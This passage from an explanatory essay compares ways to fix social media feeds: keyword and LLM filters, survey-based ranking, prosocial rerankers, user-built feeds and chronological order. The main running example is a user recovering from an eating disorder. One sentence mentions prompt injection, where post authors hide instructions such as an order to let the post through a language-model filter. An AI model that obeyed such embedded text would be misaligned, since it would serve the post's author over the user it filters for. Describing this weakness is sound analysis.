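Other evidence suggests that these requests work by changing scores. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when a user adds an interest on Facebook, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period. Facebook's "Not interested" button began in 2022 as "Show less", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). At the time, pressing it lowered the post's ranking score, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*. Facebook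 says that recommendations now respond to a written request in real time, but the response could still be small. Our user can therefore describe diet content in plain language, but she has to go back to listing words if she wants a promise of removal.

TikTok has taken a middle course. In 2025, according to Ammon News, it added keyword filters that also cover related words, so filtering out "remodeling" also filters out "renovation". Our user wouldn't have to think of every synonym, but the filter would still miss the almond video, whose caption contains no word related to dieting.

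Neither Meta's descriptions of its topic controls nor the press reports cite an independent test. Researchers could adapt Kaplan and colleagues' audit of TikTok by having one of two matched accounts ask for less diet content. They would also need to let the request expire, and to have some accounts watch the diet videos that still appear, since the system may treat watching them as renewed interest.

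### Where such filters fail

A filter that judges meaning can still miss new words. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that seven language models generally became worse at detecting disinformation as its wording moved further from the original. A list is even more vulnerable to such changes. When people adopt a euphemism the model has never encountered, our user can add it to her description, just as she would add it to her muted words.

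Many people find it hard to say what they want to avoid. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants with strong but vague feelings found it easiest to label examples, and one said that repeatedly rewriting a prompt was more tiring than labelling. But suitable examples may not turn up. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but found none to label. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having a user label a few posts and then correct a description that the software proposes. This might suit our user, who could reject the beach photo and then see whether "photos that invite comparison of bodies" is what she meant.

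Sometimes the model lacks information that a person would have. One participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the model couldn't identify them without access to the video. Another wanted to remove false statements about Portland, Oregon, but the filter's judgments didn't match their idea of what was obviously false. The same difficulty arises with insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) note in *Take the Power Back* that automated hate-speech detection often removes posts that use insults this way, as well as replies that quote abuse to criticise it, while missing real abuse of the same people.

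A meaning-based filter can also make mistakes that are harder to understand than a list's. If a muted word removes a friend's post about a newborn's weight, our user can find the word "weight" in it. But a participant whose prompt removed the comment "Jessica is the best" could only guess why. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mistake: a user who dislikes anxious marketing about technology loses a neutral introduction to how a technology developed. For someone recovering from an eating disorder, the most damaging mistake would probably be losing posts by other people in recovery, and she might never find out.

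She could check what the filter removed if it kept those posts in a folder or covered them with a label she could tap. Luther and colleagues surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had all experienced hate speech. The activists wanted ways to check and reverse a filter's decisions in every part of Instagram. But a folder full of diet posts is also a temptation, so our user might prefer to have a friend check it, or to get a weekly count of removed posts with a few borderline captions and no pictures.

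The amount of computation depends on where the filter runs. X's pool holds a few thousand posts, so a filter that checked 3,000 posts at about 200 tokens each would process 600,000 tokens each time our user refreshed her feed. Checking only the 50 posts X selects at the end would take 10,000 tokens. But X shows 35 of those, so if the filter removed more than 15, the system would have to fetch and check more. A platform could reduce computation far more by classifying each post once and reusing the result for everybody. That works for broad topics such as fitness, but not for a personal category such as diet content that excludes recovery posts.

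Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have widely considered it impractical to run a language model on every recommended post, partly because of the expense and prompt injection, in which an author hides instructions to the model inside a post, such as an order to let it through. MAP-V reduces the expense by storing its descriptions of images, but it depends on outside companies' models. When its image service failed, a cruder backup on the user's side blocked every post it handled. Those posts were 0.3% of the total but 4% of all blocks.

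The filter also needs sensitive information. Anyone bored with diets might block "keto" and "calories", but a request to keep recovery posts reveals a lot about the person who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and hope to move the whole system onto users' own devices.

When a platform runs its own filter, the company decides which topics the system recognises, how much a request counts and when it expires. Our user would have to renew a seven-day request on Threads about 26 times to cover six months, and she might forget during a bad week. The company can also use these requests to learn what people like and keep them engaged. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose plain-language instructions so that feeds follow people's conscious goals and not just their habits. A browser extension such as MAP-V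 lets the user control the rules, but it can only choose among the posts that the platform's ranker sends.

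## What happens if the ranking objective is changed instead?

After a filter removes posts from a feed, the ranking objective determines what replaces them. A ranker that favoured diet posts could still fill our user's feed with the ones her blocklist missed. If it had favoured posts she is glad to have seen, the diet posts would have ranked low without her having to name or describe them.

Any new objective needs a new proxy because no platform can observe user value directly. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* warns that even a well-chosen metric changes its meaning once it becomes a goal, which is Goodhart's law. Platforms and researchers have tried survey answers, AI ratings of how hostile or constructive a post is, users' own instructions, and plain chronological order. People who post could learn to game all of these, though some are harder to game.

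### Adding survey answers to the score

A platform can survey a random sample of viewers, predict how everyone else would answer and add that prediction to the weighted sum, as YouTube has done with its star ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop on such methods with 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. Five of the seven large platforms represented were already using surveys about individual posts. Some of the findings rest on statements from staff at unnamed companies, and others on leaked documents and published figures.

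The wording of the question can matter as much as its weight. Suppose the platform adds half the predicted probability of a "yes" to the earlier scores of the eating video and the friend's hike, with these invented predictions:

| | Friend's hike | "What I eat in a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a survey | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Predicted "yes" to "Are you glad you saw this?" | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Score with that question | 0.88 | 0.70 |
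| Predicted "yes" to "Does this match your interests?" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Score with that question | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Our user is interested in diet videos, which is exactly her problem, so a question about interests makes her feed worse.

Platforms also add quality scores, which are the same for every viewer, such as a prediction that a post is clickbait. Many workshop participants had found that quality and engagement were negatively related. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. A 2020 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very wide reach, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to strike users as "bad for the world". This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about the highest values of an imperfect measure, although a post's reach also depends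 on how Facebook ranked it.

Quality scores therefore tend to reduce activity at first, but they may bring people back more often later. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranker with fewer quality terms. After a month, this group had about 0.4% more views than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A team judged on watch time in such a test would probably have rejected YouTube's change.

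In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey answers have the same long-term benefit. Meta has since published two results. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether people will say a short video matches their interests. Of the videos it predicts will match, 63% do, compared with 48% under an earlier rule of thumb. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings came from real users, so the model evidently gave people more of what they call interesting. But Meta didn't ask them in the survey whether they were glad to have watched.

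In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers. Adding these answers to a model that predicted whether a person would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about the person's interests, or about whether the video was worth their time, made no significant difference.

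Bakhshi and colleagues then ran a 14-day experiment in which they ranked videos higher or lower based on predicted answers. Presses of "Not interested" fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or roughly one extra visit a year for someone who opens the app ten times a day. The researchers concede that two weeks can't establish long-term value to users. Their question is also a better proxy for whether users return than for whether they are glad they did, since our user might truthfully answer "very likely" about a video she wishes she could stop watching.

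A random survey is harder for authors to game than a like button because they can't choose who is asked. The weak point is predicting the survey answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with actual answers. Both of Meta's models also rely heavily on the ranker's existing predictions of behaviour, so an author who has learned to attract likes may also raise the predicted survey answer, whatever people would have said.

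Non-response is another weakness. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers to match the overall user population in age, region and activity. Weighting can't correct for differences the platform doesn't record. A user an hour into a session she regrets may be the least likely to stop and answer, though her answer would be especially useful.

The company can also game its own survey. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a change they already wanted to make. A company that wanted more watch time could presumably do this.

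An objective can also differ by subject. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to get comments or shares, and two other platforms at the workshop had special rules for political and health posts. If a platform gave no weight to watching diet videos to the end, the eating video's score would fall from 0.55 to −0.05. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos that are fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder. They also describe a YouTube change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content rather than at the average user. This approach seems promising for our user, but the platform would still have to recognise diet videos.

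### Scoring posts for hostility or civic value

Researchers have used browser extensions to test ranking objectives that platforms might never try. These extensions intercept a user's feed and reorder the posts using scores from a model.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of people's feeds. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved such posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

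People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, people who saw fewer of the posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness out of 100, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

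The original version of the study found no significant change in engagement. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, this version found that people with the cleaner feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw.

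A week-long experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, six-month experiment with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. The first moved posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning higher in the feed, and the second did the same but also moved insults and moral outrage lower. The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from 95 sources. The next table gives the average effect of all five.

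| Outcome | Change compared with the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Index of users' experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
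| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy, support for partisan violence | No significant change |

The effect on hostility is tiny, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The result could also be due to chance. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and if those were independent and nothing had really changed, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the threshold they used for hostility. A real effect is more plausible because all five rankers moved hostility in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made the same change everywhere might have a larger effect.

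The fall in users' reported experience is a stronger objection to changing the objective. It came mainly from two rankers, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Both brought in posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant fall in reported experience.

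These objectives serve a goal that researchers chose for society, and a ranker can meet that goal without giving a particular person the feed she wants. Our user's feed might even get worse, because a friendly "what I eat in a day" video isn't hostile to anyone, and a ranker that rewards compassion and personal stories could move it up.

The new proxy is the classifier's score, and authors could learn to write posts that score well. Piccardi and colleagues' system flagged a post only if it contained four of the eight kinds of content, so an author who knew the rule could keep three and drop the fourth. A politician could put two sympathetic sentences before an attack. Neither experiment tested this, because authors had no reason to adapt their posts to browser extensions used by a few thousand people. Stray and colleagues expect authors' incentives to increase the benefit, since journalists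 and politicians might become more constructive if platforms rewarded it. Polish parties became more negative in response to Facebook's formula, so a change in the other direction could happen too, but it depends on the classifier rewarding constructive posts and not merely polite ones.

Approval from real people on both sides is probably harder to fake than a particular tone. Cunningham and colleagues report that posts which attract politically varied readers tend to be of higher quality, and Twitter used a similar principle to choose which fact-checking notes to show on posts. An organised group or fake accounts might still be able to fake this approval. The ranker that Stray and colleagues tested lacks this protection because it uses a language model's prediction of who would approve.

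### Feeds that users specify themselves

A user can also set the objective herself. Her instructions then become the proxy, but they leave out some of what she wants, a problem Popowski and colleagues call the articulation gap.

Popowski and colleagues' solution is to have a language model interview users about what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome. They had 400 people describe a Bluesky feed, then interviewed some of them and asked the others to revise their descriptions with only written guidance. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the original feed. Preferences in the other group split almost evenly, so the interview questions seem to have helped more than the chance to revise. But the experiment compared two feeds that people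 had specified themselves, so it doesn't show whether they would prefer either to a platform's usual feed.

People also have to keep using such a feed. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a user's description of the feed they want into an editable plan. The tool proposes sources and rules for what to include, scores posts against them, and lets the user decide how much relevance, recency and popularity count. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building the feed took more effort than they were used to, and their comments suggested combining it with an engagement-ranked feed. The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it is better evidence that such a tool can work than that many people would want it.

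Sharing feeds reduces the effort for each user. Since 2023, Bluesky has let anyone publish a feed that others can subscribe to, and there are now more than 100,000. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of them and interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who build tools for making them. A recovery charity could publish a feed so that, during a bad week, our user wouldn't have to describe what she wants.

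However, somebody has to maintain the feed. The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed are unpaid hobbyists, and some pay for their own servers. They get little feedback from readers and can't see Bluesky's detailed records of readers' behaviour. They may never learn that subscribers have stopped enjoying a feed, whereas ad-blocking volunteers at least hear about broken pages.

Most custom feeds also work by matching keywords, so they have the weaknesses of a muted-word list in reverse. A recovery feed that collects posts tagged "recovery" would miss good posts without the tag and admit any diet advertisement that used it. The creator of one nature feed, which matches emojis and hashtags, already has to deal with spam and self-promotion.

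Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built MySky, a Bluesky feed with a more sophisticated ranker and visible settings. DiResta and Kramer (2026) explain in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that users decide how much of the candidate pool comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, subjects they have shown interest in, and popular posts. Users can then set how much the ranker should reward likely engagement and how much it should reward constructive posts.

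These settings would suit our user better than a single control over ranking. Recommendations based on her past interests keep bringing back diet videos, so she could set that source to zero and take more posts from the people she follows. She could still see a diet post that one of them shared. The "constructive" score also comes from another classifier, and authors could learn to write posts that score well on it.

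MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, compared with over 45 million accounts on Bluesky, though many of those are presumably inactive. On most large platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any ranking control apart from following accounts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them. Workshop participants still doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write full sentences to an AI assistant. The plain-language controls that Meta has since added to its feeds face the same difficulty.

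### Chronological order

A chronological feed doesn't need to predict what users will do. It usually shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Our user would stop getting eating videos from strangers unless someone she follows reposted them, which might help her more than any list of blocked words. She would also lose an easy way to discover other people in recovery. An app like TikTok would become almost a different product.

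The new proxy is recency, which authors can game by posting more. Suppose our user follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 20 times a day. The five busy accounts supply just over half of the 195 posts. If one of them doubles its output to 40, its share of her feed rises from 10% to 19%, even if its posts are no better. It can also repost old material when most followers are awake. A limit on posts per author would help, but it would make the feed less simple, and simplicity is part of what makes chronological order attractive.

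Chronological order also does nothing to remove bad posts, as the 2020 election experiments showed. Twitter users who had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts, as a share of what they viewed, than users with the ordinary feed. This may be partly because the ordinary feeds used quality scores as well as engagement, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether ranking by engagement alone would have shown fewer bad posts.

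In September 2026, Australia's government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in and chronological order the default. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that other governments may treat the plan as a trial. Meta and other companies reply that people say they want chronological feeds but always engage less with them. Hutchinson points out that less scrolling might be good for society even if it is bad for the companies.

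Making chronological order the default would probably affect far more people than offering it in the settings, as Meta does for American teenagers. In an internal Meta test, only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The other 65% changed the setting back, so a default may affect many people at first but only some of them for long. Those who switch back to the ranked feed may include people like our user, whose impulsive self finds that feed hard to leave alone.

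A legal default is easier to check than the other approaches. An inspector can see whether posts are in chronological order without access to secret weights, whereas a rule that a ranker must be "less engagement-oriented" leaves much more room for argument.

### Why platforms keep engagement in the score

Platforms have reasons besides advertising revenue to keep predicting engagement. Meta points out that most people have more posts in their feeds than they could browse in one session, so the platform needs some way to choose which ones they see. Data on behaviour is also plentiful, and some of it seems more informative than the rest. Participants at the workshop said active choices, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for whether people keep coming back.

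The companies also dispute that they rank by engagement alone. Several Instagram employees and their co-authors wrote in Lawfare that recommenders already use survey answers, the age of a post and other signals, and that Instagram excludes some sensationalist and misleading posts from recommendations.

Their best evidence comes from long experiments with chronological feeds. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more often and stay longer. Twitter's chronological group viewed about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. A better objective can't help people who stop opening the feed. If our user gave up on a chronological feed because it was dull, she would also lose touch with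 the friends whose posts she wants to see.

These experiments show that ranking keeps people on a platform better than minimal ranking does, but not that the present weights are the best available, just as beating a random selection didn't settle the argument about Netflix. Platform staff told the workshop that they find it hard to work out which weights would keep the most users in the long run. The 19 extra seconds a day on X suggest that the company could have changed its ranker to reduce political hostility slightly without losing any of its users' time. In theory, a platform that plans for the long term could do even better, as in Besbes and colleagues' model.

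Using social media less may also be better for some people. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments in which people who deactivated their social media accounts reported better well-being. If our user closes the app after five minutes because she has seen her friends' posts and nothing else tempts her, the platform will record less time spent, fewer posts viewed and probably fewer ads shown.
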